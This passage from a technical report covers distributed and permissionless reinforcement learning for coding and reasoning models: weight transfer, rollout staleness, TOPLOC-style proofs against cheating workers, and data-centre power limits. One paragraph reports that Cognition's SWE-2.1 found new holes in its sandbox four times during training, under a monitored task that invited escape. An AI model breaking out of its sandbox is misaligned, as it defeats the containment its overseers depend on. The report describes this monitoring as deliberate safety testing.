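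Dzhulgakov says a typical rollout lasted 5 to 10 minutes, and some took longer. Because each step took at least 5 minutes, an extra minute to deliver new weights added at most one update of staleness. Cursor also loaded new weights partway through rollouts, as PipelineRL does.

Each rollout had its own small virtual machine with a full development environment and a browser. Cursor's system can start more than 500 of these machines a second in each cluster and manage hundreds of thousands at once. Cursor divided the machines among several clusters, partly to get enough of them and partly so that the run could survive losing a cluster.

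That second precaution proved useful during the run, when the rollout and virtual-machine services had many partial or complete outages, none of which brought down the training job. Inside the learner, Cursor ran health checks and kept spare machines ready to replace faulty ones. It also saved rollouts in progress, including the memory of their virtual machines, and labelled each finished group with the policy version that had produced it. After a restart, the scheduler could use those labels to decide whether to keep the saved groups or generate new ones.

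Numerical errors caused worse problems than the distance between sites. The remote chips ran the model in a 4-bit format for speed, and Cursor simulated that rounding in the learner so that both would give similar probabilities. Nvidia's original version of the format, NVFP4, applies one scale factor to a block of numbers from many tokens, so one token with unusually large values can make the rounding coarser for all the others. RL diverged with this version, and Cursor switched to a separate scale for each token. Training also diverged, after roughly a hundred steps, when the engineers used a faster but approximate division.

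Making the two sides match exactly was possible, but Dzhulgakov says it might have made the system two or three times slower. He and Cassano's team aimed instead to remove about 90% of the difference while slowing the system by a few percent.

Composer 2 scored well above its starting model on two of three coding tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, developer's figure | Composer 2 |
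|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and Composer 2 had trained in the harness that Cursor used for testing, which probably accounts for part of the gain. On SWE-bench Multilingual, most of the gain disappears when Composer 2 is compared with the score that Kimi K2.5's developer reported. The extra pretraining also contributed, so the gains in the table can't be credited to RL alone. Still, on CursorBench Composer 2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%), both current models at the time. Spreading the training across regions didn't prevent a competitive result, though only a matching run at one site could show whether it made the result worse.

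Cursor uses the same weight-transfer system to train on real customers' sessions. It collects signs that a user was happy or unhappy with an answer, updates the model, and ships a new version every few hours. The product generates the rollouts, so they come from wherever Cursor serves its users. Cassano calls the method inefficient for now, because it needs very large steps and leaves GPUs idle for long periods. Each task also gets only one attempt, so there are no other rollouts of the same task to compare it with.

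### Cognition's SWE-1.7

Cognition's first RL project used 32 chips, and by SWE-1.6 Baronio and colleagues were training on thousands. For its next model, released in July 2026, the company used clusters abroad to get more capacity. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-1.7* that they trained on clusters across three continents and sent weight updates through object storage, the same kind of cloud service that Cursor used.

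The list of countries comes from ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti. It puts the learner in the United States and says the run also extended to Canada, Malaysia and Australia. The summary gets the model's name and its base model wrong, so the list deserves some caution. It does fit Cognition's own account, since the four countries lie on three continents.

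According to ZenML, a company can reserve a huge cluster by booking many months ahead, but Cognition found it more practical to combine smaller blocks of chips from several places. This became possible only after Cognition improved its early training algorithms, which could barely handle stale rollouts. Later versions tolerated a much higher average staleness, which let the chips generating rollouts work at full capacity.

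Even then, training often broke down. ZenML describes runs that went well for about 200 steps and then collapsed. After the engineers fixed the cause and restarted, the new run would follow nearly the same path, get past the old point of failure, and then hit another problem.

One recurring problem was entropy collapse, in which the policy's choices become so alike that it stops trying anything new. Pan and colleagues traced part of this to very unlikely tokens. These often appear in rollouts that have gone off track and will earn a low reward, so the learner lowers their probability, which also changes the relative probabilities of the other tokens.

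Suppose the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. It picks the third, the rollout fails, and the advantage is −1. The learner changes the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, in proportion to +0.60, +0.39 and −0.99. The first token's score rises more than the second's because the first token was already more likely. With a step size of 0.1, the probabilities become about 60.6%, 38.6% and 0.9%, so the second token is now less likely, although it played no part in the failure. Over many rollouts, such updates concentrate the policy on the tokens that were already most likely.

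Pan and colleagues reduced the effect with top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens when the model generates text. Without such fixes, they say, a strong model's reward can stop rising within a few hundred steps. Neither the effect nor the fix depends on where the rollouts are generated. Another major source of instability was the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the learner and those computed by the chips generating the text, and a run spread across sites is more exposed to this mismatch.

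The system also had to tolerate frequent hardware failures, according to CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Carlo Baronio. Pan and colleagues say that such failures never stalled the run.

Alberti sounded less relaxed in October. Gayton (2026), in *Cognition Scales AI Agent Infrastructure*, quotes him as saying that if one replica goes down, the whole training run goes down, so 99.99% reliability is a very important target. The two accounts are compatible if he meant the learner, where replicas have to average their gradients. If a rollout replica fails, only the rollouts it was working on should be lost. The target also makes sense for a synchronous learner, because if it needs 100 replicas and each works 99.9% of the time, all 100 are working at once only about 90% of the time. At 99.99% each, the figure rises to about 99%. Spare machines like those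 Cursor used shorten the interruptions.

The scores against the starting model, all from Cognition's own tests, are:

| Test | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% |

The largest gain is on FrontierCode, a benchmark Cognition created. The gains on the two outside benchmarks are more convincing, especially because Kimi K2.7 had already been through extensive RL at Moonshot AI.

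### SWE-2 and SWE-2.1

In September 2026 Cognition moved up to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes SWE-2 as building on SWE-1.7's training infrastructure and recipe. That makes a dispersed run likely but not certain, because the same software would work with every site in one country. Three weeks later, Alberti told Gayton that the company had distributed training across several countries and continents, but he may have meant SWE-1.7.

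Small sites could still generate rollouts with the larger model. Cognition cut memory use with 4-bit and 8-bit formats, and Applied Compute's work with Kimi K3 shows that a 4-bit replica runs well on two eight-chip servers. Although Cognition's new model is almost three times as large as SWE-1.7, the company reports a similar generation speed and a smaller mismatch between learner and generating chips.

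SWE-2 improved on Kimi K3 by about 4 to 6 points on each of four benchmarks, including 50.0% against 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main and 92.8% against 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These gains are more clearly due to RL than Composer 2's, because Cognition used only RL.

SWE-2.1, again trained with RL on Kimi K3, followed in November. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 24.1% for SWE-2, and 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, up from 24.2%. Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3.1 scored lower than SWE-2.1 on FrontierCode (19.9%) but higher on Terminal-Bench (59.7%). Cognition attributes the progress to a wider range of tasks and better control of rollout length, which had fluctuated and destabilised earlier runs.

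Some of the new tasks took many hours. At Cursor's pace of one update every 5 to 15 minutes, a three-hour rollout would span 12 to 36 updates, so its early text would be very stale by the end, even if all the chips were at one site.

SWE-2.1 is much better than SWE-2 at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and during training it found new holes in its sandbox four times, even though Cognition had already tested the sandbox extensively. The company had set up a task that invited the model to escape and alerted researchers when it succeeded, and they responded each time. A run with sandboxes in several regions needs the same monitoring and fixes in every region.

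### Renting rollout capacity

Cursor relied on Fireworks AI for its remote generation, and other companies now sell a similar service. The customer runs the learner and publishes each new version of the weights. The provider loads the weights onto its own chips and returns rollouts. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* argues that most teams have capacity scattered across regions and clouds, and that small weight updates make this capacity usable for RL. The performance figures for these services come from the companies that sell them.

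The most detailed figures are in Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts*. Baseten compares the old and new weights bit by bit and records a zero wherever they agree. For the open model GLM-5.3, about 0.09% of the values differed, so the 717 GiB file was nearly all zeros and compressed to 1.55 GiB. The 0.09% is close to the 0.07% that Hu and colleagues measured with one-byte weights. If GLM-5.3's weights take one byte each, the delta uses about 2.4 bytes per changed weight, which is plausible.

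Baseten's program finds the changed weights without rebuilding all 717 GiB, which an ordinary decompression program would do. It reads the commands in the compressed file, such as "copy the last 2,700 bytes", and skips those that copy zeros, because zeros mean nothing has changed. It then overwrites the weights that changed. An update takes 36 seconds on average from publication to the first response from the new policy. Decoding takes about 17 seconds, preparing the update takes 5 to 10, and the chips stop accepting requests for 6. Downloading the delta at 10 Gbps would take only 1.3 seconds, so most of the delay is processing at the receiving end.

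*Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) describes Stitch, a system from the cloud company Modal. Its explanation of the shortage is similar to Cursor's and Cognition's: a conventional RL run needs enough chips that are in the same region, on a fast network, and available immediately. Each condition is manageable on its own, but meeting all three at once is hard.

Stitch also handles rented machines that join late or fall behind. Each rollout request specifies which policy versions are acceptable. A small program beside each group of generating chips passes the request on if the chips have a suitable version. If they are behind, it fetches the missing updates first, and if it can't, it refuses the request. The reply includes the version that produced the text, so the learner can calculate how stale each rollout is.

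Jiang illustrates the saving with a trillion-weight model in a 4-bit format, whose 500 GB of weights shrink to a 500 MB delta. He didn't measure this, and it looks optimistic. At three bytes per changed weight, a 500 MB delta covers about 170 million weights, or 0.017% of the model. In a Modal run with a smaller model in an 8-bit format, about 0.5% of the weights changed per step after the start, which would give a 15 GB delta for a trillion weights. Fewer weights should change in a 4-bit format, but the format would have to account for a thirtyfold difference.

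### What the largest laboratories do

Much less evidence is available about companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Microsoft AI (2026) describes RL runs for its MAI-Thinking-1 model that lasted thousands of steps and produced specialist models for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety. The step count doesn't indicate where the rollouts were generated, because it would be the same for one building or ten. The best hint from a very large company is ByteDance's remark in the TensorHub paper that its spare chips are often in a different building from the learner.

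The known cases probably aren't typical. Cursor and Cognition rent much of their computing power, and Fireworks AI, Baseten and Modal profit if more companies generate rollouts remotely. Cassano says Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs while the big laboratories have millions. A company with millions of chips might fit a whole RL run on one campus, or might need every site it owns. Cursor later moved to Colossus 2, a giant campus.

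## Open runs over the internet, and checking work from unknown machines

Cursor and Cognition could trust the rollouts that came back because they rented their chips from companies under contract. The operator of a permissionless run can't trust them in the same way, because anyone with suitable hardware may join without vetting. A machine may return bad work by accident, or because its owner wants to get paid without doing the computing. Prime Intellect finished the first large RL run of this kind, INTELLECT-2, in May 2025.

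### How INTELLECT-2 ran

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights that had already had a lot of RL. It kept the learner on its own cluster and opened only rollout generation to outside machines, or workers. Its *INTELLECT-2* launch post says that four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough for a worker. Together they have 96 GB of memory, and the model takes 62 GB.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how a worker took part:

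1. **Join.** The owner installs a program that checks the machine's chips, memory and connection. The program records the machine on a public ledger and waits for a signed invitation from Prime Intellect's scheduler.
2. **Get a task.** The worker regularly signals that it is alive, and the scheduler hands out tasks in its replies. The worker then asks which training step still lacks rollouts and works on that one, so machines can come and go without stopping the run.
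3. **Fetch the weights.** The worker downloads the latest policy through SHARDCAST, Prime Intellect's distribution software.
4. **Generate and score.** The worker attempts its assigned problems, checks the answers itself and attaches a short proof that it used the right model.
5. **Return the file.** The worker uploads its rollouts, and an entry on the ledger alerts the validators, which are trusted machines that check the work.
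6. **Pass or fail.** The learner reads the files that pass. If a file fails, the worker is "slashed", which normally means losing a deposit, and the scheduler removes it from the run.

SHARDCAST cuts the weights into pieces and sends them through a layer of relay servers. Each relay passes a piece on as soon as it arrives, so workers can start downloading before any relay has the whole model. A worker first measures its speed to every relay, then picks among them at random, favouring the fast and reliable ones. If every worker chose the fastest relay, they would slow each other down. After the download, the worker compares a checksum with the learner's. If they differ, it throws the copy away and waits for the next version, because a second download would probably finish too late to be useful. Prime Intellect decided against having workers pass pieces to one another because that would have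 shown their network addresses to strangers.

SHARDCAST sent a full snapshot of the weights each time. The snapshot took 14 minutes on average to reach the workers, a speed of about 590 megabits a second. At that speed, a delta a hundredth of the size would have taken about 8 seconds.

Each step of the run used 4,096 rollouts (16 for each of 256 problems) and made eight weight updates. In the main experiment, the transfer took 14 minutes, and the learner had enough checked rollouts for a step about 29 minutes after the weights arrived. The total of 43 minutes is almost exactly two learner steps of 21 minutes each, so the learner trained on rollouts from two steps earlier and rarely had to wait.

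GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward, so the learner dropped such groups and kept collecting until it had a full batch. This can waste many rollouts. If the policy solves a problem 98% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed, and the group is discarded, 72% of the time. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also removed very easy and very hard problems in advance. In a trial with a 7-billion-weight model, rewards barely rose until they kept only problems the model had solved one to four times in eight attempts.

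The workers did about 4.5 times as much calculation as the learner, or 82% of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues name 18 contributors of this computing power, apparently including two of the paper's authors.

### A small gain

The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8% | 64.9% |
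| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4% | 81.5% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points amounts to less than one extra correct answer. The model got slightly worse at following instructions, probably because all its training tasks were maths and coding.

Jaghouar and colleagues blame the starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already had so much RL that there was little left to gain. It was also less stable to train than another model built on the same pretrained weights, and they suspect its earlier RL caused that too. The experiments were also short, lasting two weeks in all. These explanations have little to do with using strangers' machines, but without a matching run on a single cluster, the scores can't show whether generating rollouts on those machines reduced quality. INTELLECT-2 is therefore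 better evidence that the system works than that it produces strong models.

Prime Intellect also tried to teach the model to think for a set number of tokens, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens over or under the target. According to its launch post, it planned to use this to compensate for differences in hardware speed by giving slow machines problems with short targets. The model's task rewards rose, but it never learned to keep closely to the targets.

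### Ways to cheat

A worker earns by returning rollouts, so it gains from anything that makes rollouts cheaper to produce. INTELLECT-2 had a check for each of the obvious ways to cheat.

| Trick | Check |
|---|---|
| Generate with a smaller, compressed or altered model | A TOPLOC proof, which depends on the right model's internal numbers |
| Copy the text or write it with a small model, then run the right model over it once to make the proof | Whether the right model would plausibly have chosen these tokens |
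| Stop early to save work | The text must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10% |
| Choose only easy problems, or ones already solved | A formula picks the problems |
| Report false scores | Scores must fall within set limits |
| Send a file that crashes the learner | A test of the file's format |

The random seed for choosing a worker's problems is the worker's ledger address times the step number, plus the number of files it has already sent for that step. For example, a worker with address 7 sending its third file for step 12 would use the seed 7 × 12 + 2 = 86. The validator can repeat the calculation to check whether the worker did the problems it should have.

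The check on scores is the weakest in the table. A worker that reports a score of 1 for a wrong answer stays within the limits, and the learner would then make that wrong answer more likely. Recomputing the score would catch the false report, and for a maths problem this takes almost no compute.

Copied text is also hard to detect. A proof made with the wrong weights should fail, but a worker could run the current policy over an old rollout to make the proof. If an earlier version of the same policy wrote the text, the tokens would look natural. The formula limits this copying because the worker needs an old rollout for the exact problem it has been given.

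### How TOPLOC works

TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) is Prime Intellect's method for proving which model processed a text. It uses the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model calculates the probabilities of its next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. The list depends on the weights and all the text so far, so changing the model or the prompt changes it.

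The simplest proof would be to send the whole list for every token, but that takes 8,192 bytes per token, or 262 MB for a 32,000-token rollout. TOPLOC sends much less, in four steps:

1. After every 32 tokens, the worker takes the hidden state and picks the 128 numbers furthest from zero.
2. It notes each one's position in the list and its value.
3. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points.
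4. It sends the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, plus two more bytes that the validator needs to decode the positions.

For example, suppose the two largest numbers are 9 at position 1 and 5 at position 3. The polynomial 11 − 2x, a straight line, passes through both points, so the worker sends 11 and −2 without the positions. The validator runs the model itself, finds the largest numbers at positions 1 and 3, and puts those positions into the formula. It then compares the results, 9 and 5, with its own values. Sending the positions too would take six bytes per point instead of two. TOPLOC uses whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so the polynomial adds no rounding error.

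The proof takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. The 32,000-token rollout therefore needs 258 kilobytes of proof, about a thousandth of the size of the full lists. Making the proofs slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%.

The validator works faster than the worker because it already has the finished text. It can pass all the tokens through the model together, reading the weights from memory once for the whole text instead of once for each new token. Jaghouar and colleagues say checking a text this way can be up to 100 times faster than generating it. In INTELLECT-2, the validators also checked only a random sample, and this usually took less than a minute.

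### Telling a harmless difference from a cheat

Two honest machines, like a learner and its rollout sites, rarely get exactly the same numbers, so TOPLOC allows for some differences. It uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues compared the exponents of hidden states after 2,048 tokens (the exponent is the part of a bf16 number that gives the power of two). The exponents matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

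The validator rejects the rollout if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the remaining digits, which can take 128 values, and rejects the rollout if their mean difference is above 10 or their median difference is above 8. Two unrelated numbers would differ by about 43 on average.

| What the worker did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Right model, on various A100 and RTX 4090 chips | At most 20 |
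| Right model, with different software for one part of the calculation | At most 28 |
| *Limit for acceptance* | *38* |
| Right model, with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Right model, with other hidden instructions | At least 74 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

In these tests TOPLOC rejected no honest work and accepted no dishonest work, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the same measurements, which makes the result less conclusive. The tests on different chips also used 1,200 responses per combination, so the absence of false alarms can only rule out a false-alarm rate above roughly 0.25%. The responses were 512 tokens long, while INTELLECT-2 allowed up to 32,000. Differences grow with length, though slowly over about the first 2,000 tokens, and the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough to leave some room.

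TOPLOC can detect a worker using bf16 when the validator uses a 32-bit format, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between bf16 and the more compressed FP8. They think TOPLOC might distinguish these two reliably only if the worker and validator have the same chips and software, which a permissionless run can't require. FP8 halves the memory a model needs, so it is one of the most tempting ways to cheat. An operator could avoid the problem by letting all workers use FP8 and having validators use it too.

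Small changes to the weights are also hard to detect. In RL, about 99% of the stored weights stay the same from one update to the next, so a worker that skipped a download and kept using the previous version might well pass the check. The harm would be small for the same reason, and the learner would just be training on rollouts from slightly older weights than expected.

TOPLOC cannot tell which model generated a text. A worker can generate it with a small, fast model, run the result through the right model once and send a valid proof. The check on token choices catches this by looking for a cluster of tokens to which the right model assigns a probability near zero. Many tokens from a small model fall in that cluster, whereas the right model assigns a high probability to most of the tokens it generates itself. This is a statistical test, so a small model that imitates the large one closely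 would be harder to catch.

### How much work to check

Checking every rollout would be expensive even at a hundredth of the cost of generating it, so operators check a random sample and make cheating costly. How large the sample must be depends on the deposit. Suppose that

- w is the payment for a rollout
- s is the amount a worker saves by cheating on it
- D is the deposit
- q is the chance that the operator catches a bad rollout

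A cheat keeps s for certain, but with probability q it loses both the payment and the deposit. Cheating doesn't pay if

q × (w + D) > s

For example, if a rollout pays 1 cent and costs 0.9 cents to generate honestly or 0.1 cents to fake, cheating saves 0.8 cents.

| Deposit | Share to check if a check always catches a fake | Share to check if it catches half of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Cheating always pays |
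| 10 cents | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| $1 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| $10 | 0.08% | 0.16% |

A deposit worth 100 rollouts thus lowers the share of rollouts that must be checked to about one in 125. Even at that rate, a worker that submits 500 fake rollouts has only about a 2% chance of going undetected.

These figures assume that each fake puts a deposit at risk. But a big operator can send thousands of rollouts before the first check comes back, and it loses only one deposit if caught, however many are fake. Faking 7,000 rollouts would save it $56, so a $1 deposit would not deter it. The run's organizer also has to withhold payment for the whole batch until the checks are done.

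When deposits are large, false alarms can make checking every rollout worse than checking a few. If checks wrongly failed 0.25% of honest rollouts, and the operator checked everything and took a $1 deposit for each failure, an honest worker would lose an average of 0.25 cents per rollout. That is more than its profit of 0.1 cents per rollout, so it would leave. If the operator checked only 0.8% of rollouts, the average loss would be about 0.002 cents.

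Deposits also don't stop someone who wants to damage the model and doesn't mind paying. With a $1 deposit and 0.8% of rollouts checked, a saboteur would get about 125 bad rollouts through for each deposit lost, or 3% of one INTELLECT-2 step. Clipping would limit the effect on the policy, but the saboteur could repeat the attack under a new name.

### What workers tried in practice

The best evidence of how people cheat in practice comes from grail, a later permissionless RL network run by Covenant AI. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards contributors with its own currency. Covenant AI operated the learner, outsiders generated the rollouts, and validators checked them, in rounds of about six minutes. Templar Research's *grail-v0* explains the design.

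Grail's proof is similar to TOPLOC's but takes only four bytes per token. The worker takes the 32 largest numbers in the hidden state, rounds each to one of 16 sizes while keeping its sign, multiplies them by random whole numbers and adds up the results. The validator checks the sums at 16 positions in the text and accepts each one if it is within about 50 to 100 of the sum it computes itself. Templar Research calculates that a guessed sum has a 0.16% chance of being accepted, which for 16 sums gives about 148 bits of security. The real security is lower, because sums of random terms bunch around zero and a forger could guess zero every time. But even with a 2% chance per guess, the chance of getting all 16 right is about 1 in 10²⁷.

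Workers found two ways around the proof. Some generated rollouts with a smaller model and ran the right one only to make the proof, as Ong and colleagues had warned. Others changed the first few tokens of the answer to insert a shortcut or the solution itself. The right model then continued from there, so its numbers were genuine, but it no longer had to work the problem out. The rollouts became much shorter and therefore cheaper to generate, and grail paid per rollout.

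The second trick is worse for the learner than an ordinary fake because the policy is rewarded for reasoning it didn't do, and the learner cannot detect that the opening tokens came from somewhere else.

Templar Research responded with a check on the probabilities that the right model gives to the tokens in a rollout. It tried several statistics and kept the 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the tokens fall below, with the median as a backup for hard cases. The check covers the whole text to catch a swapped model and the beginning alone to catch edited openings. It sometimes fails honest work, so a worker is banned only if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail. Failing the proof itself leads to an immediate ban of about two hours.

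Validators in grail also recompute the scores, which fixes the weakness in INTELLECT-2's checks. However, the learner uses rollouts from workers with a good record before the validators have finished checking those rollouts, so a trusted worker could still spoil one round of training.

Another worry was that an owner could pose as many participants to get around a network's limits on what each one can do or earn. Grail makes splitting up unprofitable by weighting each worker's reward by the fourth power of its share of the rollouts. A worker with 20% of the rollouts gets a weight of 0.0016. If it split into two workers with 10% each, their combined weight would be 0.0002, an eighth as much.

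The rule works against small contributors too. Templar Research says that one A100 chip with the standard software produced about 128 rollouts a round, while the busiest worker produced over 7,000. Because the rule raises these counts to the fourth power, the busiest worker's weight was about nine million times larger. Someone with a single chip could join but would earn practically nothing.

Grail's learning results are encouraging, at a small scale. In 100 rounds, a 1.5-billion-weight model went from 12.7% to 47.6% on a set of maths problems and from 7.5% to 25% on AMC 2023, a school competition. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to format its answers as expected, since it started with only 3% right on the training problems. Training with ordinary RL software, which used fresh rollouts at every update, gave nearly the same curves. Each method was run only once.

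### Other methods of proof

Cryptography can in principle give a much firmer guarantee, a mathematical proof that a worker did a particular calculation, but it is currently far too slow for RL. On a 13-billion-weight model, Ong and colleagues compare TOPLOC with the earlier methods zkLLM, which uses cryptographic proofs, and SVIP, which trains a small extra model to recognise genuine results.

| | zkLLM | SVIP | TOPLOC |
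|---|---|---|---|
| Proof size per token | 11 MB | 20 KB | 8 bytes |
| Time to make a proof | 986 seconds | 1.7 ms | 0.26 ms |
| Time to check it | 803 seconds | 5.6 ms | 81 ms |
| Fakes accepted | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Honest work rejected | 0% if chips always agree exactly, 100% if not | 4.4% | 0% |

At those speeds, proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 23 days. Checking work with SVIP is faster than with TOPLOC, but SVIP rejects more than 4% of honest work, which would be unacceptable if people lost a deposit when their work was rejected. SVIP also needs a new extra model for every model it checks, which is a problem in RL because the policy changes every few minutes.

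Newer work has tried to reduce the trust required while keeping the compute needed for checking low. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports a method that takes about 1% as much compute as generating the text. That is close to TOPLOC's best case, so the main gain is that VeriLLM is meant to be publicly verifiable, whereas in INTELLECT-2 only Prime Intellect's validators checked the work and everyone else had to trust them. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a method intended to let someone check an answer without running the model, which would help people who have no chips of their own.

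None of these methods proves that a tool's output is genuine. A validator can check that a model processed a certain text, but the worker could have made up any search or test results in it. To check those results, the validator would have to run the command again, and a web search may give a different answer the second time.

### After INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect returned to a single cluster for its next model. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report training a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights over two months on 512 H200 chips, linked by a 400 Gbps network. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, where it beat Z.ai's finished version of the model by 8%. The gains were far larger than INTELLECT-2's, but the starting model was different and the training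 also included a long stage of learning from example answers.

INTELLECT-3 would have been hard to open to strangers. At two bytes per weight, the model takes 212 GB, so a worker would need at least nine RTX 3090 cards instead of four. A full snapshot would take 48 minutes to send at SHARDCAST's speed. The tasks were also harder to check. The model fixed bugs in code repositories in up to 200 turns and answered questions by searching the web, so many rollouts were partly tool output. In INTELLECT-2, the workers ran the model's code themselves, which Jaghouar and colleagues thought safe only for simple exercises.

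Prime Intellect wrote PRIME-RL for INTELLECT-2, which relied on volunteers, and used it again for INTELLECT-3 without them. The software can still generate rollouts on several clusters.

Permissionless RL continued in 2026 with smaller models than INTELLECT-2. Covenant AI moved up to 7-billion-weight models, sending only weight changes instead of full snapshots. It also experimented with splitting the learner. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* tested DiLoCo, in which sites train separately and occasionally merge their weights, on RL for maths problems. DiLoCo worked, and sending only the changes large enough to alter the rounded weights gave equally good results. This shrank each exchange from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB for a 7-billion-weight model. The experiment is the first direct evidence that a learner can be split during RL, though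 the models were small.

Outsiders could then contribute to learning as well as generation, but their work would be harder to check. A validator can quickly read through a rollout's text, but to verify a weight change in the same way, it would have to repeat the training that produced it, using about as much compute.

Covenant AI has let outside participants help with learning in pretraining. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants, each with eight B200 chips, trained Covenant-72B. Anyone could contribute hardware, but eight B200s are a data-centre server, well beyond a home computer.

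In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of cutting off rewards to Covenant's projects and of controlling a system that was supposed to have no single controller. Steeves did not answer the accusations directly. Dare said the company's decentralised training would continue elsewhere. Whoever was right, the dispute exposed a risk that verification does not cover. Validators can protect an operator from its workers, but the workers and the operator both depend on whoever controls the payments.

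Researchers outside the start-ups still treat trust and payment as unsolved. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) list both among the open problems for training across institutions. In their tests, they pretrained models of about a billion weights or fewer at several universities, where the participants already knew one another.

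## What dispersal does to the limit on power at one site

Cursor and Cognition spread their RL runs across sites because large blocks of chips were hard to rent. A company that builds its own data centres can buy the chips and still have nowhere to run them, because few places can soon supply a gigawatt of electricity.

### Why power at one place is hard to get

Before a large data centre can join the grid, engineers study whether the local lines and power stations could serve it at the busiest hour of the year. According to Epoch AI, requests above 200 megawatts (MW) take more than 55 months. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites waits of 7 to 10 years at some utilities. Slow equipment deliveries lengthen the wait. In 2024 a new transformer took two to five years to arrive, compared with less than a year in 2020.

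Transmission lines limit how much power one site can receive. The highest-capacity lines in the United States run at 765 kilovolts and carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus would need the full capacity of more than one.

Utilities also hesitate to build for a single customer, because AI demand could fall or a young company could go bankrupt and leave them with the bill, so some now ask for guarantees. In Ohio, American Electric Power stopped taking data-centre requests, then agreed a settlement that calls for longer contracts, minimum payments and collateral from data centres above 25 MW. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered regional grid operators to adopt a similar protection. According to Latitude Media, developers must cover the cost of infrastructure built for them even if their projects fail. Splitting a campus into 200 MW pieces wouldn't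 avoid terms that start at 25 MW, but no single utility would carry the whole risk.

Very large sites can also disturb the grid. Epoch AI notes that a big cluster's power draw can swing by hundreds of megawatts. NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids, and PJM runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. In November 2026 each sent FERC a proposal on computing loads (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

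Even so, sites have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three near a gigawatt in November 2026: New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic (1,037 MW), Colossus 2 (946 MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). These figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40% at peak. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

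Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would pass 4 GW in mid-2028, nearly twice Fairwater's planned size. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest training runs will need 1 to 2 GW each by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. One campus could therefore hold the largest run of 2028 if its owner gave the whole site to it. No campus in Epoch AI's ranking is planned to be big enough for the largest run of 2030, though the ranking leaves out projects that have not started construction.

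### How much of that power the learner needs

In dispersed RL, only the learner has to be in one place. If every chip draws the same power, then

learner-site power = total power × (1 − generation share)

A 2 GW run that spends 80% of its chip-hours on generation needs a 400 MW learner site. The other 1.6 GW can be anywhere with a suitable network connection. The answer depends heavily on the generation share:

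| Generation share | Learner site for a 2 GW run | Rollout sites together | Largest run with a 1 GW learner site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 2 GW |
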